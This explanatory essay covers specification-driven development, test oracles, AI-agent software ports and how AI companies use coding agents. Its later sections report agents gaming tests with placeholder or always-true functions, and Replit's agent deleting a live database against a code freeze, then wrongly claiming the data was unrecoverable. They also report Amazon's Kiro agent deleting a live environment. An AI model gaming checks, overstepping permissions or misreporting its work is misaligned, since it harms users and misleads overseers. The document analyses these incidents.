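A context file covers a whole project, but it doesn't describe what a particular change should do. In specification-driven development, people write a specification of the software or feature, then a plan and a list of tasks, before an agent writes any code. They keep these documents in the repository so people and agents can return to them in later sessions. GitHub's Spec Kit and similar products supply templates for them. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (Claudino, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports that the practice barely existed before 2025 and has since spread to more than 70,000 public repositories.

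A template shows where information belongs but not how much is enough. Claudino and colleagues therefore scored the documents of 114 open-source repositories on ten qualities, such as whether requirements were unambiguous and verifiable. They derived EPIC, a list of 40 practices, from the best examples. One practice is to mark open questions with a label such as "NEEDS CLARIFICATION". In a specification for the invoice export, the author could put that label next to the cancelled invoices so that the head of finance could decide before an agent did, but only if the author had thought of the question.

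Most of the 15 practitioners the researchers interviewed supported every practice. One said that without a stated requirement, the agent is "making a decision even if I don't". Another was less convinced about putting numbers on requirements, saying "now the AI figures this out". A third doubted that anyone would read all the documents agents produce to link requirements to code.

Claudino and colleagues also compared the repositories with the highest and lowest scores. The table gives the median for each group.

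| | Lowest third | Highest third |
|---|---|---|
| Share of commits that fix bugs | 20.4% | 11.8% |
| Likely bugs per thousand lines | 0.248 | 0.235 |
| Complexity per thousand lines | 162.3 | 137.2 |
| Contributors | 3 | 12.5 |

An analysis tool found nearly the same density of likely bugs in the code of both groups of projects, despite the large difference in bug-fix commits. The researchers identified bug fixes by the first word of the commit message, so part of that difference may reflect how projects label their commits. Projects with four times as many contributors may also have more time for both specifications and other work that prevents bugs. Claudino and colleagues treat the associations as ideas to test, not as evidence that better specifications cause better software.

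The scores are also based only on the documents. A specification for the invoice export could be clear, consistent and easy to verify but wrongly require commas, and a rater who had never met the customer would still give it full marks.

### Keeping the specification and the code together

A specification is only useful for later changes if it stays accurate. *Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (Grabowski, 2026) describes a system that enforces this. Each component of a program has a file that states what the component provides, how to tell whether it works and which other components it may use. A program that doesn't use a language model compares these files with the code and blocks a commit if, for example, the code uses a component that its specification doesn't list.

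The system also limits what agents can change in the specifications. An agent may add a new promise to a component, but if it removes or rewords one that other components depend on, a person normally has to approve the change first. When an agent needs a decision it has no authority to make, it files a request with its proposal and reasons.

Grabowski built the same small number-guessing game in three ways. In the first, he approved each specification before a model wrote the code. In the other two, agents wrote both the specifications and the code.

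| | Person approves each step | Supervised agents | Unsupervised agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Tests | 47 | 130 | 229 |
| Time | not given | 15 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Left for a person at the end | nothing | one request to decide | one decision to review |

Even for a game this simple, agreement between the specification and the code wasn't enough. After the first version passed its 43 tests and every automatic check, a reviewing model compared it with the written goal and found three gaps. Two concerned requirements that the program never keep data between runs and never use the network, which no test checked.

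In the unsupervised run, the reviewing model could make certain decisions in the person's place. It approved a change to a promise that another component relied on, and the system listed that approval for a person to confirm or overrule later. Grabowski concludes that running without supervision "moves the human from before to after". The experiment was one run of each kind on a tiny program, and the same model wrote and reviewed the work. But the conclusion follows from the system's design, which reserves certain decisions for a person however long the agents run.

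An agent's wrong choice is harder to correct when a person reviews it only at the end, because somebody has to undo the work built on it. This is easy in a guessing game. But if the head of finance rejected the treatment of cancelled invoices after the first exports had gone to auditors, dealing with those exports would be harder than undoing the code.

### Inferring requirements from evidence

All these methods require somebody to write the knowledge down or approve what an agent has written. Agents can also try to infer it, and SpecRover (Ruan, Zhang and Roychoudhury, 2024) was an early attempt. While searching a project for the cause of a problem, it noted what each relevant function seemed intended to do, then used those notes to write and review a fix. On SWE-bench it did more than 50 per cent better than the agent it was based on. This approach relies on the assumption that most of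 the surrounding code does what its owners want, which is usually reasonable when the task is to fix one bug.

*RepoMAS* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly how many unstated requirements agents can recover. For the coding part of the benchmark, annotators used issues, pull requests, tests and project history to list what each of 90 change requests from 12 Python projects had to satisfy. They found 539 requirements, of which the requests stated 90. A reader could infer another 164 from the request or from general knowledge. The remaining 285 would typically emerge only when someone inspected the repository or checked a draft. These proportions don't describe tickets in general, because the count works out at one stated requirement per request and the number of unstated ones depends on how finely the annotators divided the work.

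RepoMAS is a team of agents. When one of them finds a missing requirement or a conflict, it records the problem and the evidence for it. The team then revises its description of the task and repeats only the affected work. One request was for a configurable expiry time on old lock files, but it didn't specify the option's name, unit or default value. RepoMAS found enough evidence in the repository to settle all three.

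RepoMAS scored 44.7 out of 100 across coding, mathematics and questions about documents, compared with 38.3 for GPT-4o-mini working alone. When the agents recorded problems without the evidence, the score fell to 27.5. These results come from a small model released in 2024, so current models would probably do much better. The coding tasks also required only a plan, not working code, so nobody could run the result.

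The benchmark can't be used to measure how many requirements leave no evidence, because its annotators included only requirements they could support with evidence. Another of its tasks shows how evidence can mislead. The request was to let a date library read intervals written in a standard notation, and it didn't mention repeating intervals. RepoMAS found that the library stored only a start and an end for each interval, and inferred that repeating intervals were out of scope. That guess was sensible, but people request features because the program can't yet do what they want, so a limitation of the existing code is weak evidence that they want to keep it.

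Past reviews should be a better source than code for what a team objects to. Farrag describes review comments as "a visible form of project knowledge". *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) describes work by Lucena and colleagues, who use language models to turn design rules from issues and pull-request discussions into executable tests. This approach recovers only written objections, and reviewers often reject changes without giving a reason. Ghimire and Damian also describe an older method, by Maffort and colleagues, that searches a project's history for likely violations of its design. On three systems, 54 to 63 per cent of its warnings were correct, so people still had to identify the false alarms.

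### Patterns the team regrets

As the retired library shows, common practice in the code may no longer be what the team wants. To measure how often written rules and existing code conflict, Ghimire and Damian compared 184 rules from context files with the code. The rules covered which parts of a program may use which other parts or libraries. At least 33 of them (18 per cent) were already broken when they were written, usually by older code, and nearly all of those stayed broken. Ghimire and Damian conclude that such rules often describe the design a team wants instead of the one it has. Their example context file bans a library called moment and explains that "we are replacing it". A broken rule can be more useful to an agent than one the code already follows, because the agent could not have learned it from the code.

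Descriptions of where things are were much more reliable. Ghimire and Damian estimate that only 2.2 per cent of the references to files and folders in context files were real errors, compared with 3.5 per cent in READMEs, the introductory documents written for people. Context files are therefore most accurate about the information agents need least, since agents can find files for themselves.

A project's history can show that a team regrets a choice once the team has acted on that regret. If developers had replaced the old library on three pages out of ten, an agent could infer from those commits that the team was moving away from it. Comments in which developers admit to a shortcut are another clue. But the billing team's decision has left neither kind of evidence.

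Writing the rule down solves that problem but creates a smaller one, because when a context file and the code disagree, an agent can't tell from the contradiction alone which is out of date. The team may not have updated the code yet, or it may have forgotten to update the file. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Xu and Wu found that Claude Code and Codex followed an outdated instruction file in about 90 per cent of choices unless the prompt included a one-sentence correction. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

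An old rule is easier to check when the reason for it is written down. If the billing team mentioned the accented names in its warning, an agent can use the library to export an invoice for a customer called Müller and see whether the name is still garbled.

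## Can tests, existing behaviour or formal proofs replace the person?

A garbled "Müller" is obviously a fault, so an agent can check for it without asking what the owners want. Most results are harder to judge. For example, nothing in the exported file shows whether cancelled invoices belong in it. Running a program on thousands of inputs is easy, but something or someone, called an oracle, still has to distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones. An organisation that doesn't want to rely on a person for this needs another kind of oracle.

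### Four kinds of oracle

In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), Barr, Harman and colleagues sorted 694 publications by the kind of oracle they dealt with. A specified oracle compares a program's behaviour with a formal specification. A derived oracle uses other material from the project, such as an earlier version of the program or its documentation. An implicit oracle relies on knowledge that applies to nearly all programs, for example that they shouldn't crash. If none of these is available, a human has to judge the output.

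| Oracle | What it can check in the invoice export | What it misses | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit | The program doesn't crash | A tidy file with the wrong contents | Almost any programmer |
| Derived, from the old program | The other pages still work as before | How the new export should behave | Whoever accepted the old behaviour |
| Derived, from tests | The cases somebody thought of | All other cases | The author of each test |
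| Specified | Every possible set of invoices, if there is a proof | Requirements that the specification leaves out | Whoever approved the specification |
| Human | Anything the person can recognise | What the person overlooks or doesn't know | The person |

An oracle can be wrong in two ways. Let G be an ideal oracle that always gives the right answer, and D the oracle a team actually has. D is never too lenient if

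D accepts a ⇒ G accepts a

for every behaviour a, and never too strict if

G accepts a ⇒ D accepts a

Barr and colleagues point out that an oracle can't, in general, satisfy both conditions. They allow a possible exception for people, because on one philosophical view a program is correct if the human judges it to be. That view suits the cancelled invoices, where the right answer is whatever the head of finance decides, but not the semicolons, because a bookkeeper who approved a file with commas would be mistaken about the customer's spreadsheet.

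### Checks that need little knowledge of the program

Implicit oracles take little effort to use because they work on almost any program. One common method, fuzzing, runs a program on random inputs to find crashes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes fuzzing the parsers of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, around the clock. After 100 billion runs, the fuzzing had led to about 15 pull requests, which a model wrote and people reviewed.

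But many failures don't cause a crash. Prisma, a company that runs customers' programs on Bun, found that Bun's pool of database connections stopped working after the system paused and resumed. The pool still counted the dead connections as live, so new queries waited forever and no error appeared. To recognise this as a fault, a tester had to know that the queries should have returned an answer.

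A team can learn a little more by comparing several runs of the same program. Barr and colleagues give the example of a program that calculates eˣ. Even without knowing the value of e^0.3, a tester knows that multiplying it by e^−0.3 should give 1. Testers call this a metamorphic relation. For the invoice export, exporting January and February separately should give the same rows as exporting them together. Checking this would catch an export that lost the last day of January, but it wouldn't show whether the file should include cancelled invoices, because the relation holds either way. Somebody also has to think of the relation, and Barr and colleagues considered automating that step to be the method's biggest challenge.

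### Comparing the old program with the new one

When a team replaces a program without wanting to change what it does, the old program can serve as the reference implementation. The test is whether

new(x) = old(x)

for every input x that the team tries. The inputs can come from existing tests, recorded use or a random generator, and nobody has to work out the right answers. The team does have to remove harmless differences, such as the time of day printed in a file.

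This method suits a port, the translation of a program into another programming language. The people in charge don't have to list thousands of requirements, because nearly all of them amount to keeping the program's behaviour the same. Agents completed two large ports in 2026, and a team of agents also wrote a new compiler using an established one as a reference.

| Project | Size | Time | Main checks |
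|---|---|---|---|
| Part of LibJS, from C++ to Rust | About 25,000 lines of Rust | About two weeks | Identical output from the old version, and 65,359 tests |
| C compiler, written in Rust | 100,000 lines | Two weeks | The GCC compiler, test suites and real programs |
| Bun, from Zig to Rust | 535,496 lines of Zig to translate | 11 days | Its own tests, with over a million assertions |

Kling (2026), in *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*, describes porting part of LibJS, the JavaScript engine of the Ladybird web browser, to Rust. This part reads JavaScript code and turns it into simple instructions for the engine. Kling required the old and new versions to produce byte-for-byte identical instructions. None of the tests got worse, and he also ran both versions side by side while browsing the web to compare their output. The Rust version was on by default on all platforms by the end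 of February, according to Ladybird (2026). Kling, who founded Ladybird, decided what to port and what the new code should look like, and he guided the AI agents with hundreds of small prompts.

A reference can also help agents find a fault. In Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, 16 agents worked on a compiler that could build Linux, for just under $20,000. They got stuck on the Linux kernel because they all kept hitting the same bug. Carlini therefore had a program compile a random selection of the kernel's files with the agents' compiler and the rest with GCC. If the kernel worked, the bug lay outside the selection. If it failed, the program moved some of the files back to GCC and tried again, which narrowed the search. This let the agents work on different bugs in different files.

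Testing that a kernel starts correctly does not measure how fast it runs. Even with every optimisation on, the agents' compiler produced less efficient code than GCC did with none. Carlini also found that, near the end of the project, new features often broke old ones until he made the agents run stricter automatic tests on each commit.

Sumner's port of Bun cost about $165,000 at the model's public price. Bun belongs to Anthropic, whose model did the work, so the company has an interest in the result. Up to 64 agents worked at once, and the port was merged only after every test passed on all six platforms, with none skipped or deleted. The tests could be used to check the new version because they were written in TypeScript, which Bun runs, and not in Zig. Gergely adds in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that a team needs an engineer who knows the code very well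 and a test suite it can trust.

### What users have come to depend on

Hyrum's law, named after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright, is the observation that once a program has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviours, whatever its documentation promises. For example, a customer's spreadsheet might need an accidental blank line at the end of a file. This is a good reason to copy even behaviour that looks pointless. Kling's Rust code allocates registers, the slots that hold values while a program runs, the same way as the C++ version so that the output stays identical.

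Bun's tests were extensive, but they didn't cover everything its users relied on. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, where the port broke something that used to work. All have since been fixed. In one case, the new code crashed on an odd byte at the end of a piece of text, which the old code had ignored. In another, an agent had left a temporary number in place of the real one. This cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, which was too few for some real projects.

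Another regression came from a line that looked almost the same in both languages. In Zig, a certain check always runs the code inside it. The Rust version runs that code during development but leaves it out of the finished release. The code inside this check did necessary work, so a feature for reloading web pages worked in development and failed for users. A reader who didn't know this about the languages would miss the difference when comparing the two source files, but running both release versions on the same project would reveal it if somebody thought to try that feature.

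The port also made one test fail by improving the program. The test gave Bun a settings file with 25,000 tables nested inside one another and expected an error. The Rust version used less memory for each level and read the file successfully. Judging by its name, the test was meant to check that Bun reported an error instead of crashing, so its author would probably have been happy with the new result. But the test passed only if Bun reported an error, so somebody had to know why the test existed to tell whether the failure mattered.

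### When the behaviour is supposed to change

Most tickets ask for some behaviour to change, which limits what the old program can settle. Barr and colleagues distinguish a correction, which restores what the program should have done all along, from a new feature and from a change in the requirements themselves. When requirements change, the new oracle has to contradict the old one on some inputs:

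D_new(x) = ΔD(x) if the change covers x, and D_old(x) otherwise

The old program can supply D_old. Someone else has to supply ΔD, the new behaviour, and say which inputs the change covers.

Suppose the billing team asks an agent to replace the retired library on the customers page. The agent re-exports a thousand old files and compares them with the originals. The files with accented names differ, as the team wanted. If the new library also leaves out the blank line at the end, every file differs, and the largest customer can no longer load any of them. Nothing in the comparison shows which difference the team wanted. An agent can reduce the risk by preserving everything the ticket doesn't mention, which here means keeping the blank line. This is a sensible default for changes to existing behaviour, but it can't help with the cancelled invoices, because the old program has no invoice export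 to preserve.

The default can also preserve old faults. A strict comparison would have counted Prisma's broken connection pool as correct and any repair as a regression. Lahiri therefore treats changes to existing software as an open research problem. He argues that the intent behind a change includes the current code, tests and specifications as well as the request, and that researchers still need a way to express what should change and combine it with what should stay the same.

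### Who wrote the tests?

A test records one judgement about correct behaviour so that a machine can apply it repeatedly. Its value depends on where that judgement came from. Over 50,000 of the tests for LibJS come from test262, the shared test suite for the JavaScript language, which the agents had no part in writing. Bun aims to be compatible with Node.js, an older program for running JavaScript, and according to its release notes, version 1.4 passes another 1,517 tests from the Node.js suite. In both cases the tests come close to being a specification. A company's billing program has no such suite, because no other company wants quite the same program.

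Teams often ask the agent that writes the code to write the tests as well. These tests can catch slips, such as a total that leaves out the last row, but they only check the code against the agent's own interpretation of the request. If the agent wrongly assumes that the export should use commas, it will write a test that expects commas, and the test will pass.

Barr and colleagues describe a stricter arrangement, the pseudo-oracle, in which a separate team writes a second version of the program and testers compare the two. It depends on independence. Let q be the probability that the code rests on a misreading, and c the probability that the author of the tests then makes the same mistake. The probability that the mistake gets through is

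q × c

If q is 0.2 and the same agent writes both, c is close to 1 and about 20 per cent of changes contain an undetected misreading. If a different author is just as likely to make the mistake, but does so independently, c is 0.2 and the share falls to 4 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, and a second agent is unlikely to be that independent. Given only the invoice ticket, it would probably choose commas too. In the TestJack study, all 30 attempts at the log-window task differed from the reference solution in the same way, so a vote among those agents would have been unanimous.

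Hidden tests help in a different way, because an agent can't shape its code to fit tests it can't see. An agent that can see a check may satisfy it without doing the work. When Sumner asked agents to make the translated code compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders. Carlini warns that an agent's automatic checks have to be nearly perfect, or the agent will solve the wrong problem.

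Withholding a test also withholds the information in it. Someone who knows enough to test for semicolons could have put them in the ticket instead of failing the agent for not guessing them. It would be fairer to state the requirement, perhaps with an example file, and withhold tests that apply it to other invoices. Even then, hidden tests only enforce what the people who wrote them knew, and many benchmarks have turned out to contain tests that were faulty or checked too little.

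### A proof that an empty list is sorted

Tests cover a limited number of inputs. A formal proof can cover all of them, but only with respect to a formal specification, and the specification may be wrong. Take a function that should sort a list a and return the result as b. Suppose its author specifies only that the output must be in order:

for all positions i < j in b, bᵢ ≤ bⱼ

A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no elements that could be out of order. A proof checker will correctly accept the program, since the proof is valid. The author forgot to require that the output contain the same elements as the input.

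The specification is harder to repair than it may seem. For the input [3, 1, 3, 2], the correct output is [1, 2, 3, 3]. The table adds one condition at a time and each time shows a wrong output that still passes.

| Conditions on the output | Wrong output that passes |
|---|---|
| It is in order | [ ] |
| It also has the same length as the input | [0, 0, 0, 0] |
| Every value in it also occurs in the input | [1, 1, 1, 1] |
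| Every value in the input also occurs in it | [1, 1, 2, 3] |
| Every value occurs equally often in both | None |

The last condition makes the specification complete for a list of numbers.

Lahiri describes a real mistake of this kind in a specification GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements that two lists share. The specification required every element of the result to occur in both lists and forbade repeats. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but it didn't require every shared element to appear in the result, so an empty list would always satisfy it. Changing "if" to "if and only if" in one condition corrected it.

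An automatic check found what the experts had missed. It first confirms that the specification accepts outputs known to be correct, then alters each output and counts how many of the wrong versions the specification rejects. In the sorting example, a specification that only requires order would accept all four wrong outputs in the table, which shows that it is too lenient. The result depends on which wrong outputs the check tries. If it tried only [3, 1, 3, 2], the unsorted input, the same specification would get a perfect score. The check also needs correct outputs, and for the invoice export these would have to come from somebody who knew about the semicolons.

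In Zave and Jackson's terms, a proof about code shows that the program meets its specification (S), not that the specification will give the customer what the requirements (R) describe.

### Can a model write the formal specification?

Few teams write formal specifications, and Barr and colleagues note that the ones that exist soon fall out of date. Lahiri proposes that models should write them by translating what a user wants into statements that a machine can check, which he calls intent formalization. The simplest of these statements are tests, followed by assertions, which a program checks each time it runs, and then logical conditions that a proof checker can establish for every input. The most complete are specifications written in specialised languages, from which a tool can generate the program.

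Early results are promising where somebody has already written the intent down. In one study that Lahiri describes, conditions written by a model caught one in eight of the bugs in Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from Java projects. Another system, 3DGen, turned published standards into formal specifications for 20 network formats and generated proven code for reading them. People who write such standards are writing for strangers who must build compatible programs, so they leave much less unstated than someone writing a ticket does.

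*Expecto* (Lee and Heo, 2026) presents a system that builds a formal specification in small steps. A model first writes the top-level condition, describing any parts it needs in ordinary language, and then formalises those parts one at a time. After each step, a logic solver checks whether the unfinished specification could still agree with the user's examples. If not, the model must revise the latest step.

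One of their examples is a puzzle about placing a bomb in a grid to destroy all the walls. The description doesn't specify whether rows and columns are numbered from 0 or 1, but the user's example supplies this requirement. It has a single-cell grid with the bomb at row 1, column 1. That position would be outside the grid if numbering started at 0, so the solver can reject numbering from 0 before the rest of the specification exists.

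Lee and Heo tested Expecto on two sets of programming problems and on 501 Java methods from Defects4J. They judged each specification by whether it accepted correct outputs and rejected wrong ones.

| Result | HumanEval+ (164 problems) | APPS (127 problems) | Defects4J (501 methods) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed both checks | 103 | 59 | 42 |
| Too lenient | 42 | 51 | 401 |
| Too strict | 15 | 11 | 24 |
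| Failed both checks | 4 | 6 | 34 |

(Lee and Heo call a specification "sound" if it isn't too lenient and "complete" if it isn't too strict. Lahiri uses the two words the other way round.)

The results on real code are the most relevant here, and 80 per cent of those specifications were too lenient. A comment above a method often leaves out the condition that a bug violates. Expecto did well on a method for counting combinations, whose comment gave the largest safe input as 66. The specification included that limit and exposed a bug with large numbers. The comment on the billing program's export code is unlikely to mention the customer's spreadsheet.

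Expecto used GPT-4.1-mini, a small and now old model, so current models would probably do better, but the standard for passing was generous. On the programming problems, a specification only had to reject more than half of the wrong outputs, and on Defects4J it only had to catch the bug in one test. Adding three examples from the user per problem raised the number of APPS specifications that passed from 40 to 59. Three examples are easy to write for a puzzle, but each one still records a person's judgement.

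### What people are good at checking

If a model writes the specification, a person can approve it instead of writing it, but may miss errors. The experts who approved the faulty specification for shared elements were reading only a few lines, although Lee and Heo think their short, modular specifications make approval easy. Barr and colleagues describe a similar problem with Daikon, a tool that runs a program many times and lists conditions that were true in every run. For the billing program, it might report that no customer's name is longer than 40 characters, which could be a rule or just a fact about the current customers. In one study, people misclassified half of the incorrect conditions Daikon proposed.

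People seem to do better with concrete cases, such as the individual results that developers judged in the TiCoder study. The tests those developers approved could also be used to check later changes. In another experiment that Barr and colleagues describe, testers judged outputs faster and more accurately when the input text resembled real words instead of random letters. An agent could likewise show the bookkeeper a short export containing one cancelled invoice, instead of a formal condition about invoice status.

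The person judging an output still has to know what it should be. Barr and colleagues report an attempt to have strangers on the internet make such judgements. It was feasible, but the strangers needed enough documentation to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. A stranger with a good description of CSV files could spot a broken row, but would have no reason to object to commas as the separator.

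### Models as reviewers

Teams increasingly use a second model to judge code changes. In the Bun port, two reviewing agents examined each change before it was committed. They saw the change but not the reasoning of the agent that wrote it, and they were told to assume the code was wrong. Sumner separated the roles because he found that an agent that has written code tends to favour accepting it. The reviewers caught serious bugs, including one in code that compiled and looked plausible but would have freed the same memory twice.

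The reviewers were most useful for enforcing standards that Sumner could state. When he noticed agents writing long comments to excuse their workarounds, he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification. The problem stopped within a few hours. Sumner had recognised the fault himself, and the reviewers applied his judgement to far more code than he could have read. They still missed the 19 regressions.

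Sumner checked that the reviewers were catching real discrepancies, and Kling also had several models look for mistakes in the LibJS port, but neither reports how often a model's verdict matched a maintainer's. SLR-Eval comes closer to measuring that, and even its best agent scored less than half the available marks when judged against the maintainers' criticisms. But those maintainers were discussing proposals, not finished code, and a model may do better when it can run a program. FrontierCode tests whether a model can apply criteria that maintainers have written, not whether it would have thought of them itself.

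A simple agreement rate would also be misleading. In the AIDev collection, projects merged 71 per cent of agents' pull requests, so a reviewer that approved everything would agree with 71 per cent of their decisions. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A reviewer that approves everything gets a kappa of 0. One that approved 71 per cent of changes, as the projects did, and agreed with the projects' decisions 80 per cent of the time would get about 0.51. A perfect score may not be possible, since the maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human changes that their own projects had merged.

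Two models may also agree for the wrong reason. A reviewing agent that sees only the code for the invoice export has even less information than the agent that wrote it, which had the ticket. The reviewer could find a crash, a wrong total or a badly named function, but even a thorough review would give it no reason to treat the commas as a fault.

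## How far have organisations removed the person, and what has gone wrong?

Some companies now let agents write nearly all their code, and a few have stopped reading the result, even though a reviewing model can't supply facts that nobody has given it. A company can remove people from writing code, reviewing it, or deciding what to build. The large AI developers have gone a long way towards removing people from writing code, but much less far with reviewing it and deciding what to build.

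### Who still steers at the AI companies

AI generated 75 per cent of Google's new code in April 2026, up from half the previous autumn, but engineers still had to approve it (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). By October, AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. About 88 per cent of code changes there still needed a person to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026).

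The two figures don't conflict, because a model can write every line of a change and still need an engineer to correct its course three times. The 88 per cent includes cases where an engineer supplied one missing fact and cases where an engineer wrote half the code. It measures how often agents needed a person, but not whether that person contributed something they remembered, a judgement or a decision. Someone may still have looked at the other 12 per cent.

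DeepMind's safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), reports that AI had not significantly accelerated research from end to end, and that people were still involved in the parts AI was automating. A few weeks later the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The emphasis had changed, but both accounts can be true, because AI can speed up a laboratory a good deal while people still steer it.

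Tom's Hardware reports that Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code merged at Anthropic, and that a typical engineer there merges eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes engineers who direct and review code instead of typing it, and warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Tom's Hardware also reports that by May 2026 Claude was succeeding at 76 per cent of the hardest and least-specified coding tasks, up from about 26 per cent half a year earlier. Incomplete requests are therefore not a fixed barrier, but the success rate doesn't show how much Claude worked out for itself and how much an engineer told it along the way.

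OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) counted those interventions among the company's own researchers. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half of the agents' successes involved at least one intervention. People still chose the research priorities and judged which results to pursue, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November agents were finishing 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. The same agents failed three-quarters of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs a trained model.

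### Twelve times faster, or twice?

The most detailed outside study of one of these companies is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR examined internal records for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the conclusion.

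*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR mainly described AI that helps people do research, with early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of model training. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. Somebody still has to choose which idea to try next. The evidence was strongest for tasks with a clear specification and a result that a program can grade. For those tasks, a person has already stated much of what is wanted before the agent starts.

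In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but even an accurate answer could be consistent with a company that moves only twice as fast. Suppose writing code takes up a share w of a team's time, and agents make that part s times faster while everything else takes as long as before. Then

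overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − w) + w / s)

If writing code takes up half of a team's time and becomes eight times faster, the team works about 1.8 times as fast overall. If writing code took no time, the team would be twice as fast. The calculation is crude, since agents also help with analysis and planning, and faster coding changes which projects people attempt. But it explains why a company that has automated writing code soon wants to automate reviewing it. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, so human judgement has not yet become a visible limit at Anthropic.

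### StrongDM stops reading the code

StrongDM sells software that controls who may log in to a company's servers and databases, so its mistakes could be serious. In July 2025 it set up a small team whose rules were that people must not write or review code. Justin McCarthy, its co-founder and technology chief, described the results in *Software Factories and the Agentic Moment* (2026) and suggested that a team spending less than $1,000 a day on tokens per engineer still had room to improve.

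The team began with ordinary tests and found that agents could cheat on them. An agent that has to make a narrow test pass can write a function that always returns "true". The team therefore replaced most tests with scenarios, which are descriptions of something a user wants to do from beginning to end. It often keeps them outside the codebase, where the coding agents can't see them, and a language model judges the outcome. In place of a pass or a fail, the team measures what it calls satisfaction:

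satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user / all runs of all scenarios

StrongDM's product works with services such as Okta (which manages logins), Slack and Google Drive, so agents built software that mimics their observable behaviour for the scenarios to run against. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour against this software without hitting usage limits, and can test failures that would be dangerous on the live services.

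In Zave and Jackson's terms, the imitations supply part of W, the facts about the world. That works well for Okta, which publishes documentation for outsiders and answers anyone's test requests, but the largest customer's spreadsheet has no published documentation. If a team that hadn't heard about the semicolons used StrongDM's method on the invoice ticket, its imitation customer would accept commas and satisfaction would be high.

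People at StrongDM still write the specifications and decide what counts as a good outcome, so the company has moved human judgement to before the code is written. OpenAI's engineers had a similar role on a product written by agents, though they could choose to read pull requests.

| | Writing code | Reviewing code | Deciding what to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude writes over 80% of merged code | Engineers, with AI's help | People |
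| OpenAI's agent-written product | Agents | Mostly agents | People |
| StrongDM's AI team | Agents | Nobody reads it; a model judges scenarios | People |

McCarthy designed the method, and McCarthy's account of it gives no defect rates. The programmer Simon Willison, who visited the team and wrote about it sympathetically in February 2026, asked how anyone can show that software works when agents write both the program and the tests. Keeping the scenarios hidden only partly answers this, because two models can still misinterpret a requirement in the same way.

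### The database that Replit's agent deleted

An agent with access to a live system can do harm before anyone reads its work. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application on Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs programs. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent several times, in capital letters, to change nothing without his permission. Fortune and other outlets reported that the agent then deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

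The agent said that it had seen queries come back empty and had run, without asking, a command that changes a database's structure. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can produce a plausible explanation of its actions whether or not that explanation is right. The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't recover the data, but he tried and succeeded.

Replit did not dispute anything important about the incident. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, and announced a mode in which the agent can discuss a plan without changing the code.

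A fuller specification would probably not have helped, because Lemkin had already written down the rule that mattered. Narrower access would have helped, because the same command would have destroyed only test data if the agent had been working on a separate copy. Requiring approval would also have worked if the software around the model had enforced it. Lemkin thought he had set up an approval rule, but it was only a sentence in the agent's instructions, which the agent could break.

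### AWS and Kiro

The second case is more contested. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that a service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, was down for 13 hours in December 2025 after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change it. People familiar with the event told the paper that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment".

Neither the newspaper nor Amazon has published the exact instruction. If the report is right, Kiro acted as if an outage were acceptable during a repair. Deleting a faulty environment and building a new one is often good practice on a developer's own machine, where nobody else depends on it. An engineer who asks for a repair to a live service rarely adds that the service should stay up because, as Grice explained, a colleague would take that for granted.

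Amazon replied the same day in *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI*. It blamed user error, specifically a role with misconfigured permissions, and said that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same result. By default, it said, Kiro asks for authorisation before acting, but the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. Amazon also said that the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of 39 geographic regions, and denied the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS.

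Amazon and the newspaper disagree more about blame than about what happened. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment. But an engineer who knew that customers were using it would probably have hesitated, and UnderSpecBench found that agents acted almost as readily when a mistake would spread to a live system as when it would not. Broad permissions that are tolerable for an experienced employee are riskier for an agent, because the employee's unwritten knowledge of what not to do is a second safeguard.

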